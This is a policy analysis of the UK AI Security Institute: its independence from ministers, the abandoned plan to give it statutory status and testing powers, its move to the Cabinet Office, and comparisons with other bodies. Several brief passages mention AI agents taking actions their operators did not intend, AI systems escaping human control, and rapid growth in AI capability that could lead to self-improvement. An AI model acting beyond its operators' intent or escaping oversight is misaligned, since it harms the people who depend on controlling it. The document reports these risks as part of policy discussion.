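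Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that in the institute's tests, the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, which raised annual growth from about 2.8 times to more than five times. The strongest models released since then were improving faster still. These figures cover only cyber tasks and give little direct evidence of how close AI is to improving itself.

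The letter can be read in two ways as evidence about independence. The encouraging reading is that two civil servants, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned the prime minister in writing that nobody knows how to make much stronger AI systems safe, and he read the warning to MPs within about a day. His government was promoting AI across the economy and could have handled the letter less publicly. It published the full letter on its website on Monday afternoon, about ten minutes after the press release describing it, and the institute posted it too.

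The other reading is that Burnham decided when the public would see the letter. The Prime Minister's Office said he had "asked the AI Security Institute to publish" it. It came out on the day he called for international agreement on AI, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. In the same announcement, he committed AISI to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If he had wanted to keep the letter private, the directors would have had no authority to release it, and a freedom of information request would have fallen under the exemption for policy advice.

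The letter was also more welcome to Burnham than its contents suggest. He had said in September that AI would be a priority for the G20, and he told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking to them. He had talked to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. An official warning helped him make his case, so the episode shows that alarming advice can reach the public when the prime minister agrees with it, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen to advice that undermined his plans.

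A politician who presents advice can also change how people understand it. A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed to the letter a statement that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, Burnham says those words himself after the quotation ends. "Dangerous tipping point" was also his phrase. The directors' quoted warnings were more tentative, and publishing the full letter at least let readers check the difference.

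Government statisticians are better protected than AISI against interference in when they publish, although many of them are also civil servants in departments. Under a code of practice that rests on a 2007 Act, a department's chief statistician decides what official statistics to release and when, and departments announce most release dates in advance. A minister cannot hold figures back until a convenient week. The code was not written for AI test results, but a similar rule would give AISI control over publishing its findings while keeping it in government. Advice to a prime minister would probably still have to stay confidential unless the prime minister chose to release it.

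### Growth and safety under one minister

DSIT had to attract AI companies as well as test their models, and Kyle presented the renaming as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". If a minister wanted to avoid embarrassing a new partner, a team leader might soften a summary or delay publishing it by a few weeks without being asked, because officials know what their ministers are trying to achieve. An auditor or a committee would find little evidence of such decisions.

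The government answered that the two aims support each other. Kyle wrote to Onwurah that the country could not seize the opportunity of AI unless it dealt with the risks. This argument is plausible over several years, since people are more likely to use technology they trust. It is less convincing in the week a model launches, when a bad result could lose a company customers and spoil a minister's announcement.

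A better defence of the arrangement is that being close to ministers helps the institute get its advice heard. In the spring of 2026 Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the prime minister at the time, Keir Starmer, so the institute's findings could reach him through one person. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that the findings feed into officials' day-to-day dealings with companies and the national security agencies. An arm's-length body can also write to a prime minister, but it would have fewer chances to explain its advice to the people who draft speeches and set budgets. The drawback is that the government can use the same relationships to influence the institute.

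AISI's record since the Anthropic agreement offers some reassurance. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude. The partnership did not stop AISI from publishing its report in August on Claude Mythos 5's behaviour during a test, even though the story was awkward for both Anthropic and the institute.

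The July 2026 reorganisation only partly separated the two jobs. AISI went to the Cabinet Office and most work on business and science went to a new department, but Byrne's September letter lists Narayan as minister for AI in both departments. Burnham's new cabinet committee is also meant both to pursue the opportunities of AI and to manage it safely. When staff at AISI's American counterpart began answering to the White House, PBS News reported concerns about their independence. The same concern could arise in Britain, because AISI's new department supports the prime minister.

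### Whether ministers have suppressed findings

None of the press reports, parliamentary letters or company statements discussed here documents a case in which ministers suppressed an AISI finding or made the institute change one. Such a case could go unnoticed, however, because AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies, according to the New York Times. The public therefore has no full list of findings to compare with the published ones. When a minister neither confirmed nor denied a peer's account of AISI's findings in June 2026, the House of Lords had no easy way to check it.

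In the only example of withheld evidence raised at the Liaison Committee session, Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator, which he did not name, had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A developer can ask for such redactions from any tester that depends on its co-operation, including a statutory body with its own board.

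If a minister suppressed a finding, the public would most likely learn of it from a former employee. AISI hires many of its senior engineers for two years at a time, so the number of former staff who know its findings will keep growing. They remain bound by official secrecy, but a secret is harder to keep when dozens of former employees know it than when only a small permanent staff does.

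## The promise to put the institute in law

Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, but the pledge did not address AISI's legal status. The new government used its first King's Speech, later that month, to propose "appropriate legislation" for the most powerful models, again without addressing AISI's status. The list of Bills published with the speech did not include one on AI.

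Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, extended the plan in the autumn to cover the institute's status. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)* (2024) contains his clearest statement of this. On 5 November he told peers that he would introduce legislation to compel developers to submit their models before release for testing "by the relevant safety institute", and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, so that it had "a bit of independence" and a more secure future.

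Kyle repeated the plan that week at a Financial Times conference, where he said AISI would have "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". According to Tech Monitor, he said the voluntary agreements with developers were working but needed a legally binding element, and that the government would present the Bill during the current session of Parliament.

He made his strongest promise to MPs on 3 December, in the hearing transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He said AISI would have long-term objectives "set in statute" and that no minister, "including me", would be able to play games with it. He renamed the institute ten weeks later and told it what to work on.

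At the same hearing Kyle tried to reassure the industry that he would put the companies' voluntary code into law without changing it. DSIT later corrected the transcript, because there was no single code. He had meant the commitments that companies made at the AI safety summits, which differed a good deal from one summit to the next. At Bletchley in 2023 the companies agreed to let governments test models before release. At Seoul in 2024, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their own models, set limits on the risk they would accept, explain how they would stay within those limits, and have a procedure for models that exceeded them. A law based only on the Seoul promises would have given AISI no right to access a model. Kyle plainly wanted the testing duty as well, but "putting the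 commitments into law" could have meant either set of promises.

In January 2025 the government made the promise twice more. In a written answer on 15 January, it said its proposals would place binding requirements on developers and put AISI on a "permanent footing". Ministers had used the same phrase in 2023, when they turned the taskforce into an institute without changing its legal status. The government was more precise in its response to a report by the Commons science committee. It said AISI would go on a statutory footing and a consultation on binding rules would follow "shortly", according to a summary by the technology lawyers' society SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

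### How the wording changed

None of the later statements in this record repeats the promise to give the institute statutory status. In March 2025, an MP asked about regulatory powers for AISI, and Feryal Clark replied that the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate on the most powerful systems. When another MP asked about statutory powers in July, Clark did not mention that ambition. In October, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, speaking for the government in the Lords, answered a question about binding regulatory functions by describing AISI's research. In the answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, she also said that data protection, competition and equality law already applied to AI.

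AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs in December 2025 that the government's approach to AI laws had to balance growth and safety and stay adaptable. The legal change he described in that debate was an "AI growth lab" where businesses could try out products under modified regulations (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

On 26 January 2026, a Liberal Democrat peer said that eighteen months after the manifesto, the government had produced neither the promised consultation nor any draft legislation. A year earlier, the consultation had been expected shortly. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief, the minister replied that the government did not speculate about legislation in future sessions, and would keep peers informed "should and when" it brought forward a consultation.

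The session in which Kyle had promised his Bill ended that spring. After the King's Speech opened the next one, the government continued with its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, carried over from the previous session, but no AI Bill followed. On 20 May an MP asked how ministers would make sure that companies developed AI responsibly. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan listed AISI, a British industry of firms that check AI systems, and regulation at the point of use.

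The table separates promises about AISI's own status from promises about legal duties on developers or powers over them.

| Date | Statement | AISI's status | Duties or powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Labour manifesto | No | Yes, binding rules |
| July 2024 | King's Speech | No | Yes, "appropriate legislation" |
| 5 November 2024 | Kyle to a Lords committee | Yes, arm's-length body | Yes, compulsory testing |
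| November 2024 | Kyle at the Financial Times conference | Yes, arm's-length body | Yes, binding agreements |
| 3 December 2024 | Kyle to a Commons committee | Yes, objectives in statute | Yes, voluntary commitments made law |
| 15 January 2025 | Written answer | Ambiguous, "permanent footing" | Yes, binding requirements |
| January 2025 | Response to the Commons science committee | Yes, statutory footing | Yes, after a consultation |
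| 31 March 2025 | Clark's written answer | No | An ambition to legislate |
| 18 July 2025 | Clark's written answer | No | No commitment |
| 28 October 2025 | Lloyd's written answer | No | No commitment |
| 26 January 2026 | Minister in the Lords | No | A consultation, if there is one |
| 20 May 2026 | Narayan in the Commons | No | Existing regulators |
| 12 October 2026 | Narayan's speech and press release | No | Laws "wherever necessary"; possible incident reporting |
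| 6 December 2026 | Jonathan Reynolds on the BBC | No | Rejected compulsory testing |

By early December 2026 the government had introduced no Bill on frontier AI, and there was no sign of the promised consultation. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, had tried to fill the gap with private member's bills, but these seldom become law without government support. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 he again called for an AI Bill covering all sectors, and another peer suggested that a committee of both Houses should first take evidence on the proposals (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That would be sensible for such a technical law, but it would delay it by months.

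### The reasons for the delay

Ministers have said little in Parliament about why they did not introduce the Bill. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing unnamed Labour sources, reported that they had delayed it to stay close to the Trump administration. In June it reported that Kyle now preferred a broader Bill in the next session, covering copyright as well as safety. Both reports fit the change in ministers' answers between January and July.

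Kyle had always planned for existing regulators to deal with AI at the point of use, so this does not explain the change, although it was the reason ministers gave most often. He told MPs in December 2024 that regulators would be responsible for AI once companies had deployed it, and that AISI would look at the most advanced models before then. The Bill was for AISI's work before deployment, which was not any regulator's job.

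Ministers had more reason to act on AI during 2026. In a written statement of 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) described several incidents over the summer in which AI agents took actions their operators had not intended. But in early October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and even which risks they should address.

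Four days later Narayan said in a speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary", but would not "look to law alone". The only legislation named in the Cabinet Office's press release that day was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers would explore using the bill and the wider rules around it to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that escape human control. They would also consider how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. Such reports could be useful to AISI, but the announcement included no right to test models and no change to the institute's status.

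On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the fullest public case against the original plan. In a BBC interview covered by Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. He argued that companies in the United States and China develop most of these models, so a British law would have limited effect and could lead to Britain losing access to them. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that no one country could pass such a law. A week earlier, according to the Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham had told the Liaison Committee that nations must agree that humans should always keep control of AI.

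If Burnham secured an international convention on testing, Parliament would probably still have to pass an Act afterwards to enforce it, because in Britain a treaty does not by itself change the law that companies must obey.

### A statutory research body without powers

The most detailed plan for AISI's status came from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, in September 2024. Its joint paper with academics recommended making AISI an independent technical body with its own basis in law and "limited political control". AISI would develop methods for testing models, promote international standards, and support outside assessors who check developers' safety work. It could still test models itself where that advanced the science, but would not have to test every model the law covered.

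The paper's legal example was the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data in England. The guardian has a statutory position independent of the health department and issues guidance, but the Information Commissioner's Office has the power to enforce data protection law. The paper also warned ministers not to repeat what happened to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which never received the independence it was promised.

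The Tony Blair Institute did not want AISI to become a regulator, because it thought companies trusted AISI as a technical body and would trust it less if it could punish them. It wanted developers to have binding duties eventually. AISI would monitor compliance and publish its findings, while existing regulators, or ministers for a time, would impose any penalties. Parliament could therefore pass the part about AISI without the rest, which would strengthen AISI's legal position but leave its access to models unchanged.

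Staff from Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and several research organisations contributed to the paper, which notes that contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. Still, their involvement suggests that the industry was not determined to prevent AISI from becoming independent.

### A right to test models

Kyle's plan of November 2024 would have gone further and made testing before release compulsory. He never published a draft, so nobody outside government knows whether the right to test would have belonged to AISI, a minister or some other body. His phrase "the relevant safety institute" also left open whether a test by the American institute would count. The Tony Blair Institute thought it should, and that Britain need not repeat public safety tests a model had already gone through in another country that had signed the summit declarations. That would save money and worry developers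 less, but AISI could then end up reading American results instead of testing the model.

Such a law would also have to define which models it covered. The European Union used a threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, used 10^26. A Californian Bill of 2024 used a training cost of $100 million. These thresholds are rough guides to what a model can do, and they go out of date as developers learn to train models more cheaply. The Tony Blair Institute therefore recommended leaving the threshold to later regulations, along with details such as what kind of access testers would get.

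The strongest recent support for a legal right of access comes from *Guardrails for growth*, a report that MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator. It also noted that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee that AISI will get a model before release, or that companies will disclose incidents or act when AISI thinks a model is more dangerous than they do. The lack of statutory powers for model access was second in the committee's list of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

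### A regulator

A right to test a model would not stop its developer from releasing it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap, and in June a peer had asked for AISI to have such a power. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, argued in 2024 that AISI and the regulators should be able to demand models, training data and documents from developers, and to block products that looked too unsafe. It saw little point in testing a dangerous model if nobody could stop its release.

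In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a different kind of regulator. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wanted a new oversight body able to regulate the whole AI supply chain. The proposed law would be stricter for riskier uses, and members of the public could take complaints to the regulator, according to Heaton (2026) in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*. Such a regulator would deal with unfair automated decisions about jobs or benefits as well as with advanced models. This is very different from AISI's work, and AISI could advise the regulator while staying inside a department.

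Turning AISI itself into a regulator would be harder. It would need lawyers, investigators and an appeals procedure, and the same people who now help a company fix a model might later have to penalise that company. The Tony Blair Institute expected a new regulatory function to take several years to set up.

### The case for legislating

The most obvious benefit of putting AISI in law is permanence, although the Office of Tax Simplification shows that statutory bodies can still be abolished. Ministers would at least have to explain themselves to Parliament before closing AISI. How far a statute would have restrained Kyle in February 2025 depends on its drafting. If the Act had named the institute, he would have needed Parliament's authority to rename it. But his own department would have written the institute's objectives only a few months earlier, and might well have left out bias from the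 start.

It is harder to tell whether a statute would make AISI more credible. An institute with its own board could contradict a minister in public, so outsiders would have more reason to believe it when it agreed with one. But AISI has earned a good reputation without a statute, and MPs on the business committee called it an internationally recognised centre of expertise. Independence would probably matter most to its reputation if it disagreed publicly with ministers, which it has not yet done.

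The case for legal access has more evidence behind it. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the Commons science committee found in May 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, despite the Bletchley agreement. The committee wanted the next government to name any company that had refused. The White House's request in September 2026 showed that AISI could also lose access it already had. A British law would do more to help AISI get access than to help it keep access.

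### The case against

An Act can become outdated quickly. One drafted in early 2025 would most likely have concentrated on testing before public release. The business committee now also worries about models that companies use internally before release, and about dangers during training. Parliament could avoid this by giving AISI broad objectives and letting ministers fill in technical details later, but then much would again depend on the minister. A directorate is easier to redirect, but this also made it easier for the government to drop bias from AISI's remit.

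Companies might also do no more than a testing law required. The Tony Blair Institute warned that if Britain demanded very deep access, other governments might ask for the same, which would make it harder for developers to protect their secrets. These are good reasons to draft a testing power narrowly, but weaker reasons to have none, since ministers could keep it in reserve for a company that refused to co-operate at all.

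Parliamentary time is limited, though ministers can usually find time for a Bill they want. Kyle told peers that he had asked for an extra Bill on cyber security within days of a security briefing in July 2024. He got it, but that Bill was still not law in October 2026. An AI Bill introduced in 2025 might not have been law by then either, particularly if it had grown to include copyright.

Relations with Washington are the most serious objection to compulsory testing. The Tony Blair Institute accepted in 2024 that Britain had limited bargaining power, and that slowing a model's launch only in Britain would do little for safety. Reynolds's warning about access is therefore plausible, especially for a law that kept models off the British market until AISI had finished testing them. But companies still sell in the European Union despite its binding rules for the largest models, although the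 EU is a much bigger market than Britain. The lack of a compulsory testing law in Britain may please Washington, but it did not stop AISI from losing early access to models in September 2026.

All of this concerns powers over companies. An Act that only gave AISI a board and a list of objectives would require nothing of Anthropic or OpenAI, so the White House would have little reason to object, and British customers would not lose any models. In the statements since January 2025, no minister gave a reason for dropping the half of the promise that concerned the institute. It may have been dropped simply because the Bill that was supposed to include it was dropped.

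Ministers could have made AISI an arm's-length body without a Bill by setting it up as a government-owned company. The company would not have had the statutory objectives Kyle had promised MPs, and moving the staff, contracts and security arrangements would have taken work. But it could have had some of the independence he described in 2024, and ministers would not have had to wait for parliamentary time or for the US government.

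## The abolition of DSIT and the move to the Cabinet Office

In January 2025 ministers were still promising to put AISI on a statutory footing. Eighteen months later Andy Burnham moved it to another department in his first week as prime minister, without needing Parliament's permission.

### How a prime minister moves a unit

A machinery-of-government change is a decision to create or abolish a department, or to move work between departments. The prime minister makes the decision and normally tells Parliament in a short written statement, often after the change has happened. MPs do not vote on it. *Machinery of Government* (Starmer, 2025) moved responsibility for the government's own cyber security from the Cabinet Office to DSIT with immediate effect. In a statement the following April, Starmer (2026) told MPs that a national security fund "has permanently moved" from the Foreign Office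 to the Cabinet Office. Changes can also be backdated. According to DSIT's last statement on accountability, ministers announced on 17 December 2025 that the department would take over responsibility for severe space weather from 1 December.

Most Acts give powers to "the Secretary of State" without saying which one. Legally this is a single office that many ministers hold at once, so any of them can use the powers, and the government can usually move work between their departments without a legal step.

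A further legal step is needed if an Act names a particular minister, or if the work is going to a minister who is not a secretary of state. The government can then transfer the functions by an order under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975, which the King makes on ministers' advice. The order can also transfer property, contracts and liabilities. Either House of Parliament can annul most such orders but almost never does. An order that dissolves a department needs the approval of both Houses, as when they approved the dissolution of the Ministry of Agriculture in 2002. Governments have not generally used that procedure for departments under a secretary of state, such as DSIT.

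These orders tend to come months after the political decision. The order that made DSIT's secretary of state a legal person, able to own property and sign contracts under that title, took effect in May 2023, about three months after Rishi Sunak created the department.

AISI is one of the easiest kinds of unit to move because no Act gives it functions that an order would have to transfer. Its contracts and grant agreements belong to its department, and one order can transfer them with the department's other agreements. The only likely complication is that AISI's research spending probably relies on section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965. That section gives the spending power to a secretary of state, and the Cabinet Office often does not have one. But *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), the government's list of Burnham's first cabinet, gives Louise Haigh the titles of Minister for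 the Cabinet Office and First Secretary of State. The second title should let her use the power without an order.

Staff and money take longer to transfer. Civil servants work for the Crown, so they keep their jobs when their department is abolished, but managers have to move them to a new payroll and new IT systems, and sometimes a new pay scale. The Treasury moves the budget, and Parliament approves the change in the Supplementary Estimate.

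A prime minister can also change which department sponsors a statutory body, as Burnham did with ARIA, but the body's staff keep the same employer and its contracts stay in its own name. A directorate is legally simpler to move, although the move may affect its staff much more. The prime minister can also split a directorate or merge it with another team, which would normally require legislation for a statutory body.

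### What Burnham decided

Burnham took office on 20 July 2026, and the government announced the break-up of DSIT in an official statement the next day. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) summarised the statement as moving AI policy and "engagement with the AI Security Institute" to the Cabinet Office, which left it unclear whether the institute itself was moving. The government's fact sheet of 22 July resolved this by listing responsibility for AISI among the transfers.

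A fuller breakdown came only in September, in a letter from three cabinet ministers. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported how the letter divided AI and digital policy.

| Work | New home |
|---|---|
| AISI, AI strategy, use of AI in the Civil Service | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure; semiconductors, quantum and robotics | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
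| Cyber security, digital government, digital skills, broadband | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
| AI Economics Institute | Shared between the prime minister's office and the Treasury |

The general reason for abolishing DSIT was that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy", so ministers wanted the departments that dealt with industry, culture and public services to handle them. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes the phrase from a statement by Baroness Smith, the leader of the House of Lords.

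The government gave a weak reason for moving AISI. In the fact sheet, it said the Cabinet Office would lead on getting the Civil Service to use AI, and that AI strategy, public sector adoption and AISI would move there "to deliver this step change". It is hard to see how testing models for dangerous capabilities helps officials adopt them faster. The government's press release on the new AI Taskforce two days later had a single sentence on AISI.

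The taskforce's remit is to transform public services and promote growth. Ministers cited the Vaccine Taskforce as their model, as they had in 2023 for the team that became AISI. When DSIT set up the institute, it separated that team's safety research from its work on using AI in public services, but the two kinds of work are now next to each other again.

Burnham could have chosen another form for the institute. In the same fact sheet, the government announced a new OneGov Delivery Agency, within the Cabinet Office's wider group of organisations, to manage services such as recruitment, pensions, official cars and security vetting "at arm's length". It did not offer AISI a similar arrangement. It also moved several teams out of the Cabinet Office to make the centre of government smaller, so bringing AISI in was a deliberate exception. Those departures show that a team's place in the Cabinet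 Office can be temporary. The Investment Security Unit, which joined in 2023, left after about three years.

### The criticism

Most critics worried about science and technology policy in general. The Stack's *UK tech industry pleads "don't do it" to rumours of DSIT's demise* (2026) reports that the trade body techUK and the lobby group Startup Coalition published an open letter against the plan two days before Burnham took office. Dunlop called the change a mistake in a comment for the Institute for Government, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*. She wrote that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, and that DSIT had only just recovered from being set up. Ball quotes a consultant who had given up on getting any work done with the government before September or October.

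Not everyone thought DSIT was worth saving. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, listed its low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress on important policies. Howse and Figueiredo (2026) report in *What will the UK tech ministry's abolition mean for policy and regulation?* that supporters of the change argued it could eventually make technology policy better coordinated.

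A few of the criticisms apply directly to AISI. The Record pointed out that the split separated AI security from cyber policy for the first time. AISI does a lot of cyber testing, but its main partner on cyber, the National Cyber Security Centre, was not part of DSIT, so the practical damage is probably small. Computing time could be a bigger problem. The business department is now responsible for AI infrastructure, and if that includes the publicly funded supercomputers, AISI depends on another department for its priority access.

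AISI kept testing models and publishing results through the summer, so any delay from the reorganisation is not visible in its published research.

The future of other parts of DSIT stayed unclear for longer. On 3 August Chi Onwurah's committee wrote to three cabinet ministers, concerned that two weeks had passed without clear information about who would do what (Times Higher Education, *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*, 2026). Onwurah was also concerned that the receiving departments "may lack capacity to give them the attention they need" (Trendall, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026).

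The UK government sent the committee its breakdown on 8 September, seven weeks after the announcement. AISI had been assigned to the Cabinet Office, but the ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" still had no department and that some staff did not know where they would work.

### How far the transfer has gone

The political part of AISI's transfer is complete. The administrative part is much harder to confirm.

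| Part of the transfer | Evidence | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible minister | Kanishka Narayan writes about AI from the Cabinet Office | Moved |
| Official announcements | The Cabinet Office announced the new vice-chair in September | Moved |
| Staff | The July announcements gave no transfer date | Unclear |
| Budget | DSIT asked Parliament for the 2026–27 money | Formal transfer probably due in early 2027 |
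| Accounting officer | DSIT's July statement named its own permanent secretary | Unclear |
| Website | AISI's pages still named DSIT on 1 December | Not updated |

On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of the Commons business committee, about AI regulation. The letter used the Cabinet Office's address. The Cabinet Office issued its announcement about the vice-chair the same day.

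Ministers did not say in either July announcement when the Cabinet Office's accounting officer would take over responsibility for AISI's spending. Normally this would happen once the budget had moved. DSIT had published its last accountability statement on 14 July, a week before the government announced the department's break-up. The permanent secretary, Emran Mian, wrote in the statement that the arrangements would "continue to apply until a revised statement is published". For a time, therefore, the institute could have had a minister in one department while an official in another was accountable for its spending.

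The Civil Service Commission agreed to AISI's special hiring arrangements on the basis of a business case from DSIT, so after the move the Cabinet Office presumably has to take them over or ask for its own. The same applies to the researchers' technical allowance.

The references to DSIT on the AI Security Institute's website may have remained only because nobody had edited the template, so they are poor evidence that DSIT still ran the institute. However, they suggest that updating the institute's public identity was a low priority.

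### Who the institute answers to now

AISI kept the same minister, Narayan, when it changed department. Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026) notes that he had already covered the institute as a junior minister under Keir Starmer. He is now a minister of state who attends Cabinet, and Haigh is the senior minister in the Cabinet Office. He also works in the business department under Jonathan Reynolds, who is responsible for AI growth and investment.

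The arrangement for officials is less clear. DSIT had a director general for AI. In July the government said that the AI Taskforce would report to Narayan and to the head of the Civil Service, Antonia Romeo, and that the taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, would report directly to the prime minister. It did not say who AISI would report to. If the institute reports through the taskforce, the officials who manage its testers are also responsible for spreading AI through the public sector. Reporting separately to Romeo or another senior official would give it more distance from that work.

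Both the institute's new leaders already knew the centre of government. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser who had helped set up AISI, would be its director, with Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. By the November letter, AISI was calling both men directors. The official biography *Nate Burnikell* shows that he was head of safety in the original taskforce and had earlier worked in a joint No. 10 and Cabinet Office Covid team. Their experience should help them get ministers' attention, but they are still officials who carry out ministers' decisions.

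AISI also lost a link to the prime minister two months after ministers moved it to the Cabinet Office, closer to him. While AISI was in DSIT, Jade Leung held full-time roles both there and as the prime minister's adviser. At the end of September she gave up both for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. The government said it would appoint a new prime ministerial adviser in due course. As vice-chair, Leung can connect the institute with the taskforce, but the announcement did not give her charge of its budget or staff.

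The cabinet committee on AI that Burnham announced in November does not manage AISI either. Cabinet committees settle policy between ministers, and responsibility for AI is spread over at least four departments. The committee's decisions bind Narayan and Haigh, so it could affect the institute indirectly, for example by deciding which risks should take priority.

### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

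Like AISI, the earlier Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation started work without a statute and was promised one. The chancellor, Philip Hammond, announced the centre in his November 2017 Budget, to advise the government on the ethics of data and AI. In 2018 ministers said it would begin in an interim form inside the culture department, so that it could start straight away, and that they would put it on a statutory footing later. They gave it a chair, Roger Taylor, and a board of outside experts, and in 2020 it published major reviews of online targeting and of bias in algorithms.

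Ministers never introduced the legislation. The centre moved to DSIT when Sunak created that department in February 2023, and that September the government disbanded the centre's board. In February 2024 DSIT renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from its title, and later absorbed it into the department. Ministers could make all these changes without Parliament's approval.

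The centre and AISI have obvious similarities, including an urgent start, a promised law and a new name chosen by ministers. But DSIT was setting up AISI in the autumn of 2023, when the centre lost its board. Both units were part of the same department, and neither had a statute. Their legal form made it easy for ministers to build up one and run down the other, but it does not explain why they chose to build up AISI.

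### Why some units rise and others fade

The most obvious difference is the prime minister's interest. Sunak announced AISI himself and made it a main feature of an international summit, whereas the centre dated from an earlier government's plans. Hillman (2026), in *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster*, argues that the people in charge matter more than how departments are arranged. He was writing about universities and science, but the history of the two AI units supports his argument.

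The difference between the two bodies' work probably mattered as well. The centre mainly produced advice and guidance, which ministers could ignore with little consequence, and other policy teams could take over the subject. AISI has specialist testers, access to unreleased models and agreements with the companies that make them. If a minister broke it up, another team in Whitehall could not quickly replace these. The centre's best-known subject, bias, also went out of favour with ministers, and Peter Kyle later ruled it out as a focus for AISI.

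Being near the prime minister does not necessarily protect a unit. The Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, began in the Cabinet Office in 2011. Ball credits its early success partly to the Cabinet Office's power to make reluctant departments cooperate, but Dunlop points out that the service also struggled to bring about digital change from there. According to Civil Service World's *DSIT takes on responsibility for government cybersecurity*, the service moved to DSIT in 2024, in Labour's first big reorganisation. Burnham has now moved it again, to the culture department, which Ball says has little political clout.

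By these measures AISI was doing well in December 2026. Burnham had quoted its advice to MPs, the chancellor had promised it more money, and developers were giving it models again. Three prime ministers from two parties had kept it going. That is encouraging, but AISI is three years old, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation also lasted through several changes of prime minister before losing its board when it was almost five.

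## Comparison with ARIA and other public bodies

British ministers went to Parliament to set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) as a statutory body, but they made AISI a directorate. ARIA funds research that may well fail but could be very valuable if it works, in fields from brain implants to cheaper AI hardware. DSIT was responsible for both ARIA and AISI until July 2026, and both drew on the example of the Vaccine Taskforce. ITPro's *What is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)?* traces ARIA's flexible way of working partly to Britain's success with Covid vaccines. Kate Bingham, who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, is on ARIA's board, according to the agency's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026).

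### ARIA's legal position

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* makes ARIA a "body corporate", a legal person separate from the government. It is not a servant or agent of the Crown, and the Crown does not own its property. It can therefore employ people who are not civil servants, sign its own contracts, borrow money, buy land and form companies.

Non-executive members must make up a majority of ARIA's board. The secretary of state appoints the chair and most of the other non-executives, and the government's chief scientific adviser has a seat automatically. Ministers chose the first chief executive, but the chair appoints later ones and the other executive members after consulting the non-executives. The secretary of state must consent to the chair's appointments and can refuse only on national security grounds. A chief executive can serve at most two terms of up to five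 years each.

National security is also the only ground on which ministers can give ARIA orders about its work. If they think it necessary or expedient for national security, they can direct how ARIA uses its powers, and ARIA must obey. They can remove an executive member for the same reason. Peter Kyle could announce in 2025 that AISI would not focus on bias, but he had no power to tell ARIA to drop a field of research except on national security grounds.

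Ministers have less direct ways to influence ARIA. The Act allows but does not require them to give it grants, and they can attach conditions. ARIA needs their consent for what it pays its staff. It must give them information they request in connection with their responsibilities for it, including confidential information, with exceptions for data protection and legal privilege. Ministers can also remove the chair, or any other non-executive except the chief scientific adviser, on any grounds they consider appropriate. A minister could therefore put considerable pressure on ARIA, though its board could object publicly.

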